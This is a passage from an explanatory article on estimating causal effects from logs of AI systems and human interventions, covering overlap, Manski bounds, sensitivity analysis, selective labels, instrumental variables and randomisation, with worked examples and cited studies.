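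Analysts often respond by *trimming*, or dropping cases with extreme propensities. With 400 facts, dropping cases with propensities below 10% or above 90% would discard 93% of the log. The estimate would also apply only to the remaining cases, unless the intervention has the same effect in every case.

The conflict is less severe if the recorded facts largely repeat one another, or if only a few of them influence the intervention. If doctors choose the treatment by tossing a coin, for example, recording more facts doesn't help predict it. But an analyst who relies on a few facts needs exchangeability to hold given those facts alone.

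### Keeping only the confounding part of a text

A prompt or conversation contains many such facts. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) examines an extreme case, in which the intervention is itself a property of the text. The question is whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. The email's topic may be a confounder, and one way to control for it is to adjust for the whole text. But the whole text also shows whether the email is polite, so every propensity is 0 or 1.

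Their solution is to keep only what helps to predict the outcome. They train a language model to make two predictions from each text X, one for polite texts and one for rude ones:

η(X) = (E[Y | rude, X], E[Y | polite, X])

They then estimate the chance that a text is polite from these two numbers alone, and use the results in a doubly robust estimator. Words that reveal politeness but have no connection to the confounders can drop out of the estimate. The method still requires overlap in the confounding part of the text. If every complaint about fraud were rude and every other complaint polite, the method could not separate the effect of rudeness from the effect of the topic.

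Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effects. The method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 57% to 87% of runs, depending on the setting. Intervals from the outcome model alone contained it in at most 2% of runs.

They also applied it to real complaints about financial companies. Before adjusting for the text, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a response within 15 days. After adjustment, politeness raised the chance by 20 points. The outcome model alone gave almost the same estimate, 19.5 points, so the change of sign came from adjusting for the text rather than from the new estimator. Both estimates assume that the text contains every common cause of politeness and response time.

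Zhang and Cai address a different case, in which the true propensities are moderate but a model given too many words estimates them as nearly 0 or 1. Their method, CATR, selects a small set of words to adjust for. It predicts the treatment and the outcome from these words and compares the prediction errors. If the errors are related, the selected words have probably missed a confounder, so training penalises any relationship between them. Unrelated errors still don't prove that the selected words capture every confounder.

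In tests on intensive care notes with simulated treatments and outcomes, 10.7% of CATR's estimated propensities were below 3% or above 97%, compared with 29% and 31% for two existing methods. Its doubly robust estimates were off by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.32 and 0.35. Simpler models that predicted only the outcome had smaller errors, about 0.14, but their confidence intervals contained the true value only about a fifth of the time.

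Zhang and Cai used real records to estimate how intravenous fluids affect readmission to intensive care. With CATR, the share of extreme propensities fell from 20.4% to zero, and three estimators that had given effects with different signs now gave the same sign. This is encouraging, but nobody knows the true effect. Good overlap is also weak evidence of success, because discarding the entire note would produce it too. The theory behind the comparison of errors also assumes that random variation in the outcome doesn't depend on the patient, which is generally false for a yes-or-no outcome such as readmission.

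### Can large models generalise across the gaps?

Developers could reply that none of this requires exact overlap, because a large language model recognises when differently worded texts mean the same thing. The UltraFeedback experiment provides good evidence for this. Its reward models were right about two thirds of the time on similar pairs that were not in their training data, using a language model with only 8 billion parameters. Newer models may well do better.

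D'Amour and colleagues explain that, in theory, assumptions about outcomes can replace some of the overlap. Suppose a company's chatbot hands a random half of small refund requests and all large ones to a human. Human handling raises satisfaction with small requests by 10 points. If the effect is the same for large requests, the company can apply the 10-point estimate to them too, even though the log contains no large requests that the chatbot handled alone.

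The log can't show whether the effect is the same for customers with a lot of money at stake. They might value a human far more, and a model that predicted a 40-point effect for them could fit the log equally well. A larger model's predictions for these missing cases would be different, and perhaps better, but the log couldn't confirm them either.

Generalisation therefore works best when the only gaps in the data are in wording. It helps less when features rarely occur separately, as the shifted pairs showed, and it does not correct confounding. A model that generalised perfectly from the drug-interaction questions would learn the experts' preference for jargon and apply it to new questions.

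For the refused questions about medication doses, a large model may have learned from its other training how people react to such advice. Its predictions could therefore be useful, but we can't check them using the 10,000 refusals.

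## What can still be learned when the assumptions fail?

If a log contains 10,000 refusals and no answers, the approval rate for answers could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Most logs have smaller gaps, and an analyst can calculate how much the missing cases could change the estimate.

Suppose people intervened in 800 of 1,000 cases, and 10 of the other 200 went badly. If nobody had intervened, those 10 would still have gone badly. The 800 could have added anything from no bad outcomes to 800, so the harm rate without intervention lies between 1% and 81%. In symbols, with Y = 1 for a bad outcome and A = 1 for an intervention,

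P(Y = 1, A = 0) ≤ P(Y(0) = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1, A = 0) + P(A = 1)

Economists call such limits *Manski bounds*. James Robins derived them in 1989 and the economist Charles Manski did so independently in 1990, according to *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014). The bounds require consistency and an outcome with a lowest and highest possible value, but not exchangeability or positivity. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) applies the same formula separately to each kind of patient.

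The range is as wide as the share of cases with an intervention, 80 percentage points here, and more records would not narrow it. For a yes-or-no outcome, bounds on the effect of an intervention always span 100 points and include zero, so they can't show whether the intervention helps or harms. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports that Cochran used such bounds in 1953 for surveys with missing answers, but abandoned them because they were often too conservative.

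### Adding one assumption

If people step in on the worse cases, the 800 would have gone badly at least as often as the 200 that people left alone, 5% of which went badly. The range then narrows to between 5% and 81%. To lower the upper end, the analyst needs other information. If experts reviewed the interventions and could rule out harm in half of them, the upper end would fall to 41%.

Sometimes a wide range is enough for a decision. In the left-turn example, the safety driver stopped 950 of 1,000 turns, and 10 of the other 50 ended in a crash. Without further assumptions, the crash rate without takeovers is between 1% and 96%. If the driver stopped the more dangerous turns, that rate is at least 20%, so the turn is more dangerous than the longer route, where 3% of journeys ended in a crash. But if only one of the 50 had crashed, the lower limit would be 2%, and the log would not be enough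 to tell which option was safer.

The assumed direction of bias has to be correct. Richardson and colleagues use a hypothetical study of 2,000 HIV patients, 1,400 of whom chose to take the drug AZT. In each group, 500 people died, which is 36% of those who took it and 83% of those who didn't. Without further assumptions, the data are consistent with AZT lowering the death rate by up to 70 percentage points or raising it by up to 30. If the people who took it were sicker to begin with, it lowers the death rate by at least 48 points. If they were healthier, the reduction is at most 48 points, and the drug might be harmful.

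Real records can support opposite conclusions in the same way. Tabarrok (2008), in *Manski Bounds*, a set of lecture notes, goes through a study by Manski and Daniel Nagin of 13,197 young offenders in Utah. Courts sent 11% of them to residential programmes. Of these, 77% reoffended within two years, compared with 59% of the others. The table shows the possible effect of residential programmes on reoffending, in percentage points, for those with at least two earlier referrals:

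| Assumption about judges | Possible effect | Possible effect, also using districts |
|---|---|---|
| None | −65 to +35 | not reported |
| They choose whatever makes reoffending less likely | −4 to +13 | +2 to +6 |
| They send the worst offenders to the programmes | −65 to +2 | −62 to −11 |

The last column assumes that a court's district affects sentences but not how well the programmes work. An analyst can then calculate a range for each district and keep only the part common to all the ranges. The programmes increase reoffending under one view of judges and reduce it by at least 11 points under the other. As Tabarrok notes, these conclusions depend much more on the assumptions than on the data.

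The same question arises when someone reviews an AI system's drafts, because they might correct the worst drafts or the ones that a correction would improve most. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the range.

### How much hidden confounding would change the answer?

*Sensitivity analysis* starts with an estimate that assumes exchangeability and measures how badly that assumption would have to fail to change the conclusion. Richardson and colleagues trace the idea to a 1959 argument about smoking. If smoking did not cause lung cancer, some unrecorded factor would have to be linked to smoking and linked to lung cancer at least as strongly as smoking was.

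For the AZT patients, a hidden factor could explain the whole 48-percentage-point difference if it raised the risk of death by 60 points and was 80 points less common among people who took the drug, since 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A doctor might reasonably doubt that a factor this strong had gone unnoticed.

The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Tan introduced in 2006, expresses the strength of hidden confounding as a single number, Γ (gamma). Let e be the propensity estimated from the log, P(A = a | X), and let e* be the true probability for cases that also share the same potential outcome, P(A = a | X, Y(a)). The model assumes that

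1/Γ ≤ [e* / (1 − e*)] / [e / (1 − e)] ≤ Γ

In words, hidden confounding can multiply or divide the odds of an intervention by at most Γ. When Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. With no limit on Γ, the analyst is back to the Manski bounds. The true inverse probability weight, 1/e*, lies between

1 + (1/e − 1) / Γ  and  1 + Γ(1/e − 1)

In the example of 1,000 cases, people left 20% alone, so each of these cases has a weight of 5. If Γ = 2, the true weight of the 10 that went badly could be anything from 3 to 9, and they would stand for between 30 and 90 cases. Other values of Γ give these ranges:

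| Γ | Harm rate without intervention |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 3% to 9% |
| 5 | 1.8% to 21% |
| 10 | 1.4% to 41% |
| No limit | 1% to 81% |

If another option is known to cause harm in 10% of cases, leaving cases alone is safer as long as Γ is below 2.25. People who disagree about the exact amount of confounding may still agree that Γ is below 2.25.

### A policy that has to beat the default

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, use this model to learn a treatment policy. They compare each candidate policy π with a default π₀, such as treating nobody. The *regret* of π is its average loss minus the default's. For each candidate, they find the weights allowed by Γ that make its regret largest, then choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

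minimise over π: the maximum, over all allowed weights, of V(π) − V(π₀)

Here V is the average loss, so lower is better. The default has zero regret under any weights. The method therefore departs from it only when another policy has a lower estimated loss even in the worst case. Kallus and Zhou prove that, if Γ is large enough to cover the real confounding, the chosen policy does no worse than the default apart from sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow.

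They tested the method on data from the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study and a randomised trial of hormone replacement therapy side by side. In the observational study, women on hormones had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. In the trial, they had more, and the trial's researchers stopped the treatment early because its risks, which also included breast cancer, outweighed its benefits. One likely explanation for the difference is that women who chose hormones also tended to exercise and eat well.

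Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational study and tested them on 13,594 women from the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure minus an invented bonus for treatment, to represent relief from menopausal symptoms. With a bonus of 0.93, two policies that assumed no hidden confounding did worse than treating nobody. The robust policy did 0.24 worse than treating nobody when Γ was about 1.05, but 0.47 better when Γ was about 1.2. At about 1.35 it did 0.08 worse, possibly by chance, and at very large values of Γ it treated nobody.

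A cautious policy can also leave out people who would benefit from treatment. When Kallus and Zhou made the bonus large enough for nearly everyone to benefit, the ordinary weighted policy did better because it treated more people. Their study shows that a policy learned from real confounded choices can do harm when tested in a trial, but it doesn't show who should take hormones, because the bonus was artificial.

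### Choosing Γ for AI data

Γ can't be determined from the log, but the recorded variables can provide a benchmark. Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each one in turn to see how much the estimated odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, most variables changed the odds by no more than about 20%, although age mattered more. Someone who thinks no hidden factor is as informative as age might therefore consider values of Γ up to about 1.2. Kallus and Zhou also plot how each policy would perform if the real confounding were stronger or weaker than the level assumed in training. A policy trained with Γ = 1.14 remained safe up to about 1.2 and lost little if there was less confounding.

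For the coding agent that a reviewer could correct twice, the developer could judge how large Γ should be by leaving out the test results and seeing how much the odds of a late correction change. The reviewer makes a late correction in 65% of all tasks, 40% of those with passing tests and 80% of those with failing tests, so leaving out the results changes the odds by a factor of up to 2.8. If the reviewer might also have noticed something that is missing from the log and as informative as the tests, Γ should be at least 2.8.

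For chatbot logs, leaving out a whole topic or the user's history would make more sense than leaving out a single word, because other words often carry the same information. Γ is 1 by design for a router that uses only the logged prompt, but it may need to be much larger for a moderator who can see an account's private reports.

Kallus and Zhou consider only one decision. Over ten decisions, with a limit of 1.2 at each step, the overall weight could be wrong by a factor of about six. A larger Γ also doesn't correct for a label that covers several different interventions, or supply the data missing because a rule always fires. If a small experiment gives a result clearly outside the predicted range, the developer knows that Γ was too small or that some other assumption failed.

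### Strict and lenient reviewers

People who make the same kind of decision often differ in how readily they intervene, so one reviewer's log may contain outcomes that another's lacks. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the term *selective labels* for data in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes are seen. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, for example, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, face the same problem when comparing an algorithm with judges, because the data include crimes only by released defendants. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general difficulty of evaluating a new system on data collected under the one it is meant to improve.

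A method called *contraction* starts with the most lenient decision-maker. Suppose two code reviewers each get 1,000 randomly assigned changes written by an AI agent:

| Reviewer | Changes approved | Approved changes that caused faults |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Strict | 700 | 56 (8%) |

A developer wants to know whether a risk model could do better than the strict reviewer. The model ranks the lenient reviewer's 900 approved changes and rejects the riskiest 200. If 50 of those had caused faults, 40 faults remain among the other 700, compared with 56 for the strict reviewer. The log contains the outcome of every change in this comparison.

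The comparison assumes that the model would also have rejected the 100 changes that the lenient reviewer rejected. If it would have approved some, its true number of faults could be higher. Contraction also can't evaluate a model that approves more than 90% of changes, since no reviewer was that lenient.

Lenient reviewers also narrow the Manski bounds. From the strict reviewer's log alone, the fault rate if every change were approved could be between 5.6% and 35.6%. The lenient reviewer's log narrows this to between 9% and 19%. Extending a straight line through the two observed fault rates, 8% at 70% approval and 10% at 90%, gives 11% at full approval, but the 100 changes the lenient reviewer rejected may be much worse than a straight line would give.

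In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used differences among nearly randomly assigned judges in New York City to estimate the average risk of misconduct for white and for Black defendants, including those the judges jailed. They found that the disparate impact of judges' decisions accounted for two thirds of the gap in release rates between the two groups.

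### Reviewer assignment as an instrument

Random assignment to reviewers can also serve as an instrumental variable, which DeconfoundLM used to estimate the effect of popularity. Suppose strict editors correct 60% of a chatbot's drafts and lenient editors correct 20%. Users complain about 6% of the answers that went to strict editors and 10% of those that went to lenient ones. The estimated effect of a correction on complaints is

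(6% − 10%) / (60% − 20%) = −10 percentage points

The calculation divides by 40% because only that share of drafts would get different treatment from the two groups. It needs several conditions:

- Assignment must be random, at least among similar drafts. If strict editors get the difficult topics, the comparison is confounded again.
- The two groups must differ in how often they correct drafts.
- The choice of editor must affect complaints only through whether the draft gets a correction. This fails if strict editors also make better corrections.
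- Strict editors must correct every draft that lenient ones would. This fails if one group is strict about facts and the other about tone. In many studies of judges, the corresponding condition appears to fail.

Even when all four assumptions hold, the estimate of −10 points applies only to the drafts on which the editors would disagree. The method can't show how many complaints the 20% of drafts that every editor corrects would have drawn without a correction, or how many the 40% that no editor corrects would have drawn with one. If 10% of the first group and 5% of the second actually drew complaints, correcting every draft instead of none could change the complaint rate by anything from −24 to +36 points. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) recommends reporting both the estimate for the middle group and the bounds for all drafts, because either alone leaves out useful information.

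Some cases look so dangerous that even the most lenient person intervenes. For these, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using the experts' agreement in place of the missing outcome. If every doctor sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, a model would learn to treat them as high-risk despite their low death rate. This works when experts agree because they know something, but if they merely share a habit or a prejudice, the model will learn that instead.

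### Recording and randomising more

Developers can avoid some of these problems by collecting better data. For each answer, they could store the model version, the full input, the sampling settings and the probability of the text. When a person intervenes, the log should contain what the system was about to do, what the person did instead and what they could see at the time. This logging doesn't change what users experience, but storing more of their conversations reduces their privacy.

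They could also randomise a small share of harmless choices, such as the order of two answers or whether a reply ends with a goodbye. If a company makes ten million such choices and randomises 1% of them evenly between two options, it has 50,000 cases of each and can usually estimate a difference in approval to within about 0.6 percentage points. Randomly leaving out "bye" at the end of conversations would have shown Meta whether goodbyes led users to give more hearts.

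Published accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe a good deal of randomisation, but much of it was used to compare whole models, as when OpenAI tested the flattering version of GPT-4o and Meta tested a chatbot trained on users' heart reactions. Meta's advertising team came closer to testing individual texts when it used advertisers' own tests of different wordings for the same ad.

Randomisation must also cover the intervention that hides the outcome. In the prescription reminder example, if the clinic randomises only the wording, the nurse's calls still hide which patients would have refilled without them. If a short gap in the medicine is safe, the clinic could have her wait three extra days before phoning a random 5% of patients, and record who refills in the meantime.

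Even a confounded log can reduce how much experimentation is needed. Sharma, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *On Under-exploration in Bandits with Mean Bounds from Confounded Data*, consider a stroke drug that works very well within three hours of the first symptoms but is riskier later. If doctors gave the drug only to patients who arrived in time, and the log omits the timing, the drug will look better than the alternative for everyone. The paper derives bounds on each treatment's average result. It assumes that doctors saw the missing information and chose the best treatment, and that analysts know limits on how much the treatments differ. If one option succeeds at least 30% of the time and another at most 25%, nobody needs to test the second. The remaining options still need testing, but the bounds can reduce how often the system tries the poor ones.

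### Asking people for their reasons

A choice between two answers gives a reward model at most one bit of information. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to pick up a box big enough for toys. In every comparison, the big box is red and the small one is blue. A reward model that scores red boxes higher fits the data perfectly, but it will favour the wrong box if the colours change. If the person adds "because it is larger", the model can use that reason to distinguish size from colour.

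Their method, ReCouPLe, represents the robot's behaviour and the stated reason as lists of numbers, φ and ψ. It splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Both parts contribute to the reward. Training makes the first part explain the person's choice, and a stricter version also penalises any difference between the two options in the second part. A looser version only encourages the first part to matter more, which suits cases where people choose for many different reasons.

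Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on simulated tasks in which the larger cube always had the same colour, then swapped the colours. In one picking task, the model trained without reasons chose correctly 60% of the time, and the stricter version of ReCouPLe 82%. When the models had to work from images, the model without reasons scored 17%, far below chance, because it had learned to follow colour, while the stricter version of ReCouPLe scored 71%. On one pulling task without images, ReCouPLe did worse than the model without reasons, scoring 86% compared with 91%.

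Raters may not have to explain every choice. ReCouPLe scored 78% on the picking task with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, compared with 54% for a model trained on that task alone without reasons. Varying the wording of the reasons raised ReCouPLe's score from 82% to 87%.

But the researchers generated both the choices and the reasons by computer, so the reasons were always true. Real people may give a respectable reason for a choice they made on impulse, or may not know why they preferred an answer. Even a rater who gives a true reason may not be typical. A pharmacist can explain why she likes technical answers, but most patients will still prefer plain ones. Reasons are more useful here if they reveal the confounder, for example when the pharmacist adds that she needs the details for her work.

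### Training on fresh data

A developer can also collect new ratings for the current model's answers instead of reweighting old ones. These answers come from the model the developer wants to improve, so the weights stay close to 1 and the effective sample size stays large. Cursor's real-time training of Composer on users' responses is a documented example from a deployed product.

Collecting new data doesn't correct for who asks the questions, who leaves a rating or what people did after the reply. The new data can also keep the same gap indefinitely, as in the radiotherapy example. If a chatbot always refuses questions about doses, its new logs will still contain no answers to them.

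### When randomising would be wrong

It would be wrong to send high-risk pneumonia patients home at random, tell a safety driver to let a random share of dangerous turns continue, or leave credible threats online to see what happens. Randomising is easier to justify when experts disagree about which option is better and researchers can stop the experiment if one turns out to be harmful, as they did in the hormone trial.

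Developers can sometimes randomise something less dangerous. The pneumonia team, for example, suggested randomising which doctors see the model's advice. Assigning cases at random among qualified reviewers also gives every case a level of care the organisation already accepts, provided even the most lenient reviewer is safe.

Simulation can supply outcomes that nobody should cause on purpose, as in Waymo's replays of takeovers. It works best over a few seconds of well-understood physics. Simulating how a user responds to advice about medicine is much less reliable, because the developer has to decide how such people behave.

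Where simulation isn't credible, experts can estimate what would have happened without the intervention. Their estimates are more useful as ranges than as single labels. Suppose experts judge that between 100 and 300 of the 800 cases in the first example would have gone badly. The harm rate without intervention is then between 11% and 31%. An organisation that will accept no more than 5% can therefore reject a plan to stop intervening, even if the experts are wrong about dozens of cases.
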